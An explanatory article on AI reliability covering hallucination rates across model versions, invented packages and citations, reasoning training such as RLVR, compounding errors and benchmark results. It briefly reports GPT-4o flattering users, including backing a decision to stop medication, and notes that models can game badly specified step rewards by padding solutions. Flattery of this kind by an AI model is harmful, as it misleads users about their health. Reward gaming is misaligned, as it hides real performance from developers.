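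The six metrics are probably two measures, the share of wrong claims and the share of flawed answers, each applied to the three sets of prompts from August. If so, the increase in all six is weaker evidence than six independent increases would be, because the two measures come from the same text and tend to move together. There may be only three independent results, which would all rise by chance 1 time in 8, compared with 1 in 64 for six. OpenAI showed the error rates in a chart without stating the values in the text, so the size of the increase is hard to judge.

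Luna's health scores make luck a less likely explanation. The table below combines Infobae's figures for the two October versions with OpenAI's figures for the August version. The scores are out of 100, after OpenAI's adjustment for length.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | GPT-6 Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
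| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

All four scores fell between the two October versions. Luna's score on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of conversations about mental health, also fell, from 51.73 to 48.68. The new version's standard error was about 0.97. If the old version's was the same, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × 0.97 × √2, or about 2.7 points, slightly less than the 3.05-point fall.

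(HealthBench isn't a pure test of facts. Its graders use criteria written by physicians, which also reward things like asking for missing details. But a model that has started to make more mistakes about medicine should lose points on it.)

The move from August to 7 October is harder to read. On the main HealthBench test, GPT-6 Luna scored lower than GPT-5.6 Luna, but it also wrote answers more than twice as long, 3,361 characters on average against 1,567. OpenAI's August adjustment takes off 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. If the October adjustment was the same, undoing it gives these raw scores:

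- August: 50.7
- 7 October: 50.4 + 8.1 = 58.5
- 29 October: 48.2 + 5.8 = 54.0

GPT-6 Luna did much better than its predecessor on the raw scores but worse on the adjusted ones. Which scores are the better measure depends on how much patients benefit from longer answers. The 29 October update lowered both scores.

The average answer became about 12% shorter on 29 October, which should have reduced the share of flawed answers, but error rates rose. The August update of GPT-5.6 Sol made answers both shorter and more accurate, so brevity alone can't explain the rise. The new training may have removed qualifiers that kept statements accurate, such as "except in August" from "The museum is free on Sundays, except in August." Or training the model to change its tone may have affected other behaviour, such as how readily it expresses uncertainty. OpenAI's published results don't show which explanation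 is correct.

OpenAI had a serious reason to reduce flattery. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to an older model, GPT-4o, after users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote. One person said it had supported their decision to stop taking a medication. OpenAI said at the time that it had given too much weight to instant feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. But Infobae, citing the AI news site Mixed, reports that OpenAI's note on the October update included no sample conversations or comparative results on flattery. Outsiders can therefore see some of the accuracy lost in the update but can't check whether it reduced flattery.

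### Gemini on an outside test

Google's Gemini models show how much the tendency to guess can change between versions. On the original AA-Omniscience test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest, a figure called the conditional hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis reports conditional rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both on the revised test, v1.1.

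The questions and grader differ, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. Still, the revision can't plausibly explain the whole fall, because other models guess a great deal on v1.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on v1.1, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable got 22% of the questions wrong. That is about 69% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

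For Gemini 4, the same arithmetic gives Carbon's accuracy and an upper limit on Argon's. If A is accuracy in percent and h is the conditional rate as a fraction, the net score equals A − h(100 − A). Carbon has a net score of 54 and an h of 0.11, so its accuracy is (54 + 11) / 1.11, or about 59%. Argon's net score isn't among the three highest, so it can't be above 46, the third highest, and its accuracy can't be above about 48%.

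| Model on v1.1 | Accuracy | Conditional rate | Error share | Partial or abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% at most | 4% | 2–4% | about half or more | 46 at most |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Google released Carbon shortly after Argon. For every hundred questions, Carbon gets at least ten more right than Argon and at most two or three more wrong, but the conditional rate nearly triples. Even if Argon's accuracy is as high as 48%, it would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

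Some news reports confused the two measures. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate because it has the highest net score, although Argon has a lower hallucination rate. The article also treats Carbon's score of 54, on a scale from −100 to 100, as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable. This slightly understates Carbon's reliability, because it gives a wrong answer to only about one in twenty of these deliberately difficult questions. Its score is low mainly because it leaves many of them without a full answer.

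Google says, in Tom's Hardware's wording, that Carbon cuts unsupported claims "twice as much" as Argon does. This might mean that Carbon makes half as many of them as Argon, or that it improves twice as much on some earlier model. Both readings are consistent with the outside test, because a model can stick more closely to its evidence in long responses and still be more likely to attempt a trivia question from memory.

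Memorized questions don't seem to distort the v1.1 scores much. Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions and kept others private, so a model that had trained on the public ones should do better on them. Across the 86 models tested at v1.1's launch, net scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991, and the average was 0.2 points lower on the public set.

Testers have also begun to penalize factual errors in tests of professional work, which makes it harder to isolate improvements in accuracy. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a model completes legal assignments that require finding facts in several documents. A submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, passed at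 more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. The higher pass rate may mean that Astra invents less, or that it overlooks fewer of the other requirements.

### How quickly findings about errors go out of date

A published finding that models make a kind of mistake describes the models researchers tested, and their successors may behave differently. New AI research can have "a very short shelf life", the computer scientist Mark Finlayson told Axios in *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026). Academic publishing adds a delay. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 research records. One was published only three days after a journal accepted it, but the newest model it tested was already about 287 days old.

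In November 2026, Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings on 20 models to measure how such findings age. They classified 22 (44%) as expired, 17 (34%) as weakened, 8 (16%) as persisting, and 3 (6%) as stronger. More than three quarters no longer held in full, which is a good reason to check the date and model names before repeating any statistic about hallucination.

The exact shares are uncertain. Fifty findings is a small sample. Even if Queen and Zou had drawn them at random, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way on the expired share and 10 on the persisting share. Findings that are easy to rerun may also expire at a different rate from the rest of the literature. The study hasn't been peer reviewed.

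When a published failure no longer appears in newer models, that doesn't necessarily mean the models have improved in general, because publication itself can prompt the fix. AI companies read the research, and Finlayson complained to Axios that they spend their time on models that "respond to observed problems" and leave the research to academics. If a company trains its next model on a well-known kind of failure, scores on the published test will improve a lot. Similar failures that nobody has written about may remain, and retesting old findings can't detect them.

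Some findings should last longer than others. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* contrasts model rankings, which a single new release can overturn, with research on students' trust in AI or on how hospitals adopt it. Such research depends on people and institutions, which change more slowly than models do.

### Invented packages and citations

Progress has been much less obvious for invented software packages. A package is ready-made code that a program loads by name. When a model's code calls for a package that doesn't exist, the program usually fails. But if models often invent the same name, an attacker can publish malicious code under it and wait for somebody to install it.

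In a comparison of how often models invent package names, the best model of 2026 did no better than the best model of 2024. If general gains in factual accuracy carried over to package names, two years of upgrades should have improved the best score. The typical model may still have improved, since this result compares only the best model from each year. Separate research on generated code found that large models also invent packages, so using a bigger model doesn't remove the problem.

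Models may invent package names for several reasons. Package names follow patterns, so a false one can look exactly like a real one. A model also can't have learned about packages published after its training. And a line of code that imports a package has to name one, even when the model is unsure and would be able to say so in a conversation. Checking every name against the official registry would catch most invented names, but not those an attacker had already registered.

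Outsiders can also count invented citations. One audit estimated that research papers from 2025 contain 146,932 of them, though an estimate of this kind isn't accurate to the last few digits. The total covers only false references that got past authors, reviewers and editors. It depends on how many researchers use AI to write and how carefully they check the output, as well as on how often the models make things up, so it isn't a measure of a model's error rate. It is also little evidence about the models of late 2026, which didn't exist when those papers came out.

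A falling error rate can easily go together with a rising total. The number of flawed answers that ChatGPT gives in a week is

number of users × answers per user × share of answers with an error

OpenAI counted about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025. By October 2026 there were more than 1.2 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. If 2.4 times as many users each asked as much as before, the error rate would have to fall by 58% to keep the weekly number of errors from rising. A 21% cut, as from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, would leave that number 90% higher. The cuts of 62% and 68% that OpenAI reported in August would be enough only if they applied to everyday questions as well as to difficult ones about medicine, law and finance.

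Answers per user have probably risen too. In August, Mynavi News reported that OpenAI was removing the message limit for text chats on the free plan. If the average user now asked twice as many questions, the error rate would have to fall by 79% to keep the total number of errors the same.

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs only the error rate, but a journal editor has to deal with the total number of errors. Suppose a model invents 4% of the references it writes and its successor invents 2%, while the number of AI-written references in submitted papers grows fivefold. Each author who uses the new model gets half as many false references per paper, but journals receive two and a half times as many in total.

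## What multi-step reasoning is and how training improves it

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate results that depend on one another. A model can know every fact a question requires and still combine them badly. In a standard example, which appears in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three balls each. To find how many he has now, a model must first work out that the two cans hold six balls and then add six to five. If it gets the six wrong, the total will almost certainly be wrong too.

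"How many tennis balls does a standard can hold?" is different. It tests recall, because the answer is a single stored fact.

Faulty reasoning can also produce a correct answer. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is right, but the method is invalid. To see how often this happens, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read models' solutions to problems the models rarely got right. One model had reached the right answer to 25 such problems in school math, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. On AIME, a difficult American math contest, that was true of five out of six problems. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that lucky answers matter more as problems get harder.

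A model may also have memorized the problem. If the problem about Roger was in its training data, it can write "11" without doing any addition. Changing his five balls to seven would expose this if the model still answered 11. Training can leave traces that outsiders can detect. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's solutions to problems used in its reinforcement learning resemble one another more closely than its solutions to unfamiliar problems do.

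### From prompting to reinforcement learning

The simplest method is prompting, which leaves the model unchanged. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples, with their intermediate steps written out, before each question. With this prompt, Google's PaLM 540B set a record on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts the later finding that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could trigger similar behavior without examples. Writing the steps out helps because a model generates each new token from the text before it, including its own. If it has written "6" as an intermediate result, it can use that number when it adds 5 in the next step. The examples affect the model only while they are in the prompt. They can't supply a skill the model lacks, and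 the method worked well only in sufficiently large models.

Another approach is to sample several solutions and choose among them. Models pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The simplest way to choose is voting, which takes the most common answer. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, voting will usually pick the right one, but it lowers accuracy if the model gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Voting helps more with reasoning than with recall because, according to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), errors from gaps in knowledge tend to be similar across samples, while other errors vary.

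Instead of voting, a developer can train a second model to score the solutions. An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer was right, and a process reward model learns from whether each step was right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used both kinds to pick the best of up to 500 solutions to each problem. The process model picked correct solutions more often at every amount of training data. The test may have exaggerated this advantage, because faulty solutions to its problems could easily reach the right answer. Neither voting nor scoring can help if none of the solutions reaches the right answer.

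Developers can also use step scores to train the model that writes the solutions. This tells the algorithm where a solution went wrong, and it can penalize a bad step even when the final answer is right. The difficulty is getting the scores. Human labels are expensive, so one automatic method, which *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes, has a model write eight continuations from each step and checks where they end up. This measures whether the model can still reach the right answer from that point, so a mistake that it usually repairs may get a good score. Step rewards can't teach a distinction that the scorer misses, and scorers have trouble with long solutions. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of the runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)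 adds that badly specified step rewards are easier to game. (A model might pad its solution with trivial but correct steps.)

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers avoids step labels. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The version in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) has the model write a group of solutions to each problem, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. With a simple check of the final answer, a solution gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its training signal is

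(its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

Every token in a solution gets the same signal, so if a wrong step leads to the right answer by luck, the algorithm reinforces that step too. The method also needs answers that a program can check, such as a number or code that passes a set of tests, so it can't directly teach a model to write a fair legal argument. If all eight solutions are wrong, each score equals the average and the signal is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model may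 therefore learn nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarizes a proof by Jia and colleagues (2025) that, in some settings, the extra difficulty of learning from final answers rather than from steps grows only as a power of the solution's length, not exponentially. A developer who can easily check answers may therefore reasonably prefer many more problems to labels for each step.

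The last method, more reasoning effort, applies when someone uses the model. The model learns nothing from it, but can write more intermediate results and check them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and asked for the sum of the numbers for certain words. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed with more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the version of V3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, could handle more than 100. That comparison combines the effects of effort and training, but just prompting for a chain of thought also helped a great deal. Extra effort can't provide a missing fact unless the model can work it out or look it up.

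### The arithmetic of compounding error

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the result, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. A model completes n steps half the time when pⁿ = 0.5, which gives n = ln(0.5) / ln(p). When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, n is about 0.69 / e.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
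|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | almost 0% | 34 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

Each time a model's error rate per step halves, the length of the tasks it can finish roughly doubles. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the model's score on a test of single steps, but it would let the model finish tasks about twice as long.

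For the word sums, Sinha and colleagues reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 could sum 2,176 words in one go with at least 80% accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps and Gemini about one per 540, which would make their single-step accuracies 99.99% and 99.8%. Most tests couldn't detect that gap, but it would be enough for GPT-5 to sum about 18 times as many words as Gemini.

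In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same formula by applying it to single tokens. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as answers get longer. But *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that this is accurate only if errors are independent. A model uses its earlier output as input when it writes each new token, which can make later errors more or less likely.

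### When errors aren't independent

Sinha and colleagues used another version of their test to check whether the error rate stays constant over a long task. The model received one word per turn and had to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69, so the error rate was rising as the task went on.

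Part of the reason was that the text got longer. To isolate the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's past totals was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Even models with over 200 billion weights, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, did worse after one with errors. But Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on were about equally accurate whatever the history contained. They worked out each turn afresh, without referring back to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped models without that mode.

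The running total seems to be a weak point. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted extra text into long sequences of trivial steps and found that it damaged a counter, which the model had to rewrite at every step, far more than it damaged the processing of each step. Real work also depends on results carried from one step to the next. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how one missing filter in a database query can produce a wrong table that later steps treat as correct, so the final report may be internally consistent but wrong.

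Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept errors from spreading by splitting the task into single steps. Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. A separate call to a model chose each move, seeing only what it needed for that move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead. If the right move has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

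1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is about 36% when k = 3 and 99% when k = 4. Meyerson and colleagues report that their system completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models.

Sinha and colleagues had found that voting on complete answers barely increased the length their models could handle. The two results are consistent because, when almost every long solution contains an error, there may be no majority for the correct solution, but a majority can still be right about each step. Voting on steps requires someone to divide the task into steps in advance, and the right answer to each step must be at least as likely as any wrong one. These conditions are easy to meet for a puzzle with a known solution and much harder to meet for a tax dispute.

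A model can also do better than the formula predicts by repairing its mistakes. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but fixes 90% of those errors before they do harm, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The evidence that models can do this unaided is mixed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that asking a model to correct its reasoning without outside feedback doesn't reliably help and sometimes hurts. In one comparison, GPT-3.5, with an initial accuracy of 66%, fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model, with 94%, fixed only 16.7%, perhaps only because its few remaining errors were harder. Feedback from the task, such as an error message, should make repair easier. When the research organization METR read failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it found that newer models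 were much better than a 2023 version of GPT-4 at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. Repairs take extra steps, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

Recent flagship models still perform worse as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which one event must physically cause the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score stayed comparatively stable when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the software around a model can matter as much here as the model itself.

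It is not yet clear whether the risk of failure rises or falls during ordinary long tasks. METR had timed people on software tasks and then tested models on the same tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a constant chance of failure for each minute the task takes a person fitted the results well. At that constant rate, a model with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing a task that takes people twice as long. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk falls as a task continues.

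But a curve drawn across many tasks can't show this. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5% and falls to about 1.1% after 50 steps, because nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, even though the risk within each task never changes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's are compatible even with a rising risk. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they show how much the tasks differ. Zhao's analysis of such runs suggested a rising risk for all five leading models in METR's first data release. In the second release, the result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose length came from timing people. The analysis also rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and the pattern could arise because longer tasks are harder per minute.

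### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

RLVR rewards only solutions that the model has written, so it is unclear whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or just makes it more likely to write solutions it could already produce. Researchers try to distinguish these by giving the model many attempts and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 2%, the model will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. Training that raises p to 60% would therefore greatly improve the results users see but hardly change pass@256.

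Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in this way. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that RLVR had found nothing fundamentally new and had made some solutions too rare to appear. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend what a model could solve.

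Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reach a similar conclusion from 13 saved copies of a one-billion-weight model. During training, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They take the 94.5% starting figure as proof that the model could already solve the problems. That is fair for most of them, but the rise at 256 attempts could include a few newly solvable problems, and it is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. Their better evidence is that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity were no better at detecting planted reasoning errors at the end of training than at the start.

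The argument that training adds new ability begins with an objection to how people interpret pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts during RLVR, its success rate on that problem is probably around 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that further training on such problems can't raise their pass@256 but can make the model's solutions less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. In the paper's experiments, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

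A falling total could therefore hide some gains, and Chen and colleagues found them. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although the model lost a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the tests they used. (Their method gives wrong answers a negative score, so it can learn from a group of failures by making those failures less likely.)

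The gains from the full method, which concentrates training on problems the model seldom solves, are modest. Pass@256 stayed at 78.5% on one of the harder tests and rose from 80.9% to 81.1% on the other. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems. Failing all 256 attempts also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

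*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked for new ability inside models. It found 13 features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts) that had no measurable role in reasoning early in RLVR but had one by the end. Training may have built these features, or it may have connected existing patterns to the model's reasoning for the first time.

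Cai and colleagues got a much larger improvement by combining reinforcement learning with training on a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on the teacher's solutions to them, and then applied RLVR. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues would expect this result, since the new material came from the teacher.

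All these experiments used fairly small models, and outsiders can't repeat them on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI doesn't publish the base model behind it. GPT-6 Astra's reinforcement learning may be extensive enough to produce effects that small experiments miss.

The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to, because errors compound over many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves skills a model already has, and that this lets it complete longer chains of steps. If a model gets each step of a 30-step problem right 70% of the time, the chance of a fully correct attempt is about 0.002%, and 256 attempts would include a success only about 0.6% of the time. At 90% per step, a single attempt works 4% of the time, and 256 attempts almost always include a success. The model can improve this much without learning any new kind of step. Whether this counts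 as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* cites experiments in which RLVR taught models to combine skills from pre-training, but whether it can teach an entirely new skill remains unclear.

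## How far reasoning scores have risen and what they measure

In 2025 the best models failed almost every question on the hardest reasoning tests. By late 2026 their successors had nearly perfect scores on some of them. Corrected questions and better test software explain part of the rise, but the rest is still large.

| Test | Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | best tested | 3.0% | no tools |
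| | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | very high effort |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | best effort setting |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | best listed score |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | best tested | 0.5% | official harness |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | official harness |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | best tested | about 5% | original questions |
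| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | best tested | under 10% | no tools |
| | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | with tools |

Most of the recent ARC scores come from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests. The April figure comes from a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, and the September scores for the last two tests come from OpenAI's launch table for Astra.

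### What the questions look like

An ARC-AGI-2 question shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be "fill every closed shape with the color of the dot inside it". The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People with no training can solve these puzzles, which require almost no factual knowledge.

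The top scores on the test are now approaching the maximum. Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-1, already leaves almost no room for improvement. Ten of the entries that ARC Prize lists between June and November 2026 have the same score on it, 98.5%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the single puzzle with a small game that has no instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

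The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with a human baseline, so a model that finishes a game with too many actions loses points, as do people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so a model at 30% was closer to the average tester than "humans solve 100%" suggests.

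FrontierMath is a collection of original math problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Mathematicians write problems whose answers a program can check but nobody could plausibly guess. In one published sample, from an easier tier, the solver must find a polynomial of degree 19 with certain properties and compute its value at 19, which has 25 digits. The test checks only the answer, so a model can get credit for a correct number without a valid proof.

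The Tier 4 set appears to have only 41 problems, which fits most of the scores in OpenAI's table. On a set that size, 40 right answers give 97.6%, 36 give the 87.8% listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and each problem is worth 2.4 points. Forlini found that OpenAI's page listed Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, 78% and 83% at different times in the day after launch. The largest change amounts to four problems, the same as the gap between Fable and Astra in the final table.

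Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, which specialists in many fields wrote to be too hard for the models of 2024. One well-known question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A model that lacks the relevant fact will probably fail, however long it reasons about anatomy. The test therefore measures a mixture of knowledge and reasoning, and tools such as web search can supply the knowledge. The rise from under 10% to 65.0% is hard to interpret because the earlier models had no tools.

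The same upgrade can raise scores a lot on one test and very little on another. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 55 points with ARC Prize's own harness, and the score on FrontierMath rose by about 15 points. The score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, had little room left to rise and went up by 1.4 points, from 94.6% to 96.0%. But Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which averages many tests, rose by only 0.3 points, from 60.9 to 61.2, even though it was far from its ceiling.

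A model can do well on one kind of puzzle and badly on a related kind. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### METR's time horizon

The research organization METR measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which isn't capped at 100%. This is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a five-hour horizon may take only twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

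METR measures human times by paying people with relevant professional experience to do the tasks and timing them. The tasks range from choosing the right file, which takes seconds, to programming and machine-learning projects that take many hours. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who gave up are likely to be those who would have needed longest. METR estimates the time for tasks without a successful human attempt.

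The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve gives 80%.

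In November 2025, METR originally estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is 9% as long. If the chance of failure were the same for every minute of human time, success on a task of length t would be 0.5 raised to the power t/h, where h is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, or about an hour and a half.

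Opus 4.5 was much less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon suggests. At a constant failure rate, a model with that horizon should complete 94% of 27-minute tasks. Opus 4.5 completed about 80%, so it failed roughly three times as often. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, the fitted curve gives it a 40% chance of success, compared with 25% at a constant failure rate.

People who want to hand over work without checking it need a success rate closer to 99%. Taken literally, the curve puts Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That estimate is unreliable because it depends on the exact shape of the curve far from the 50% mark and on whether the shortest tasks contain any faults. But it does show that a five-hour horizon at 50% success is little evidence that a model can work unsupervised.

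The low ratio could mean that Opus 4.5 failed unpredictably on half-hour tasks, or that it always solved some of them and never solved others. Retrying would help only in the first case.

The gap between the two figures hasn't closed in newer models. In February 2026, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, so the second was 7% of the first. METR later lowered the first figure to about 12 hours. For the original GPT-4, from 2023, the first figure was about 4 minutes and the second about 37 seconds, or about 15% of the first.

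A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. A commenter noted that the 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, have historically grown at the same rate. If both trends continue, then about a year after a model like Opus 4.5 can do a task half the time, new models would do it 80% of the time, since Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 11 times its 80% horizon.

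Long horizons are much harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added more tasks and re-estimated older models. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide, with a 95% range for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

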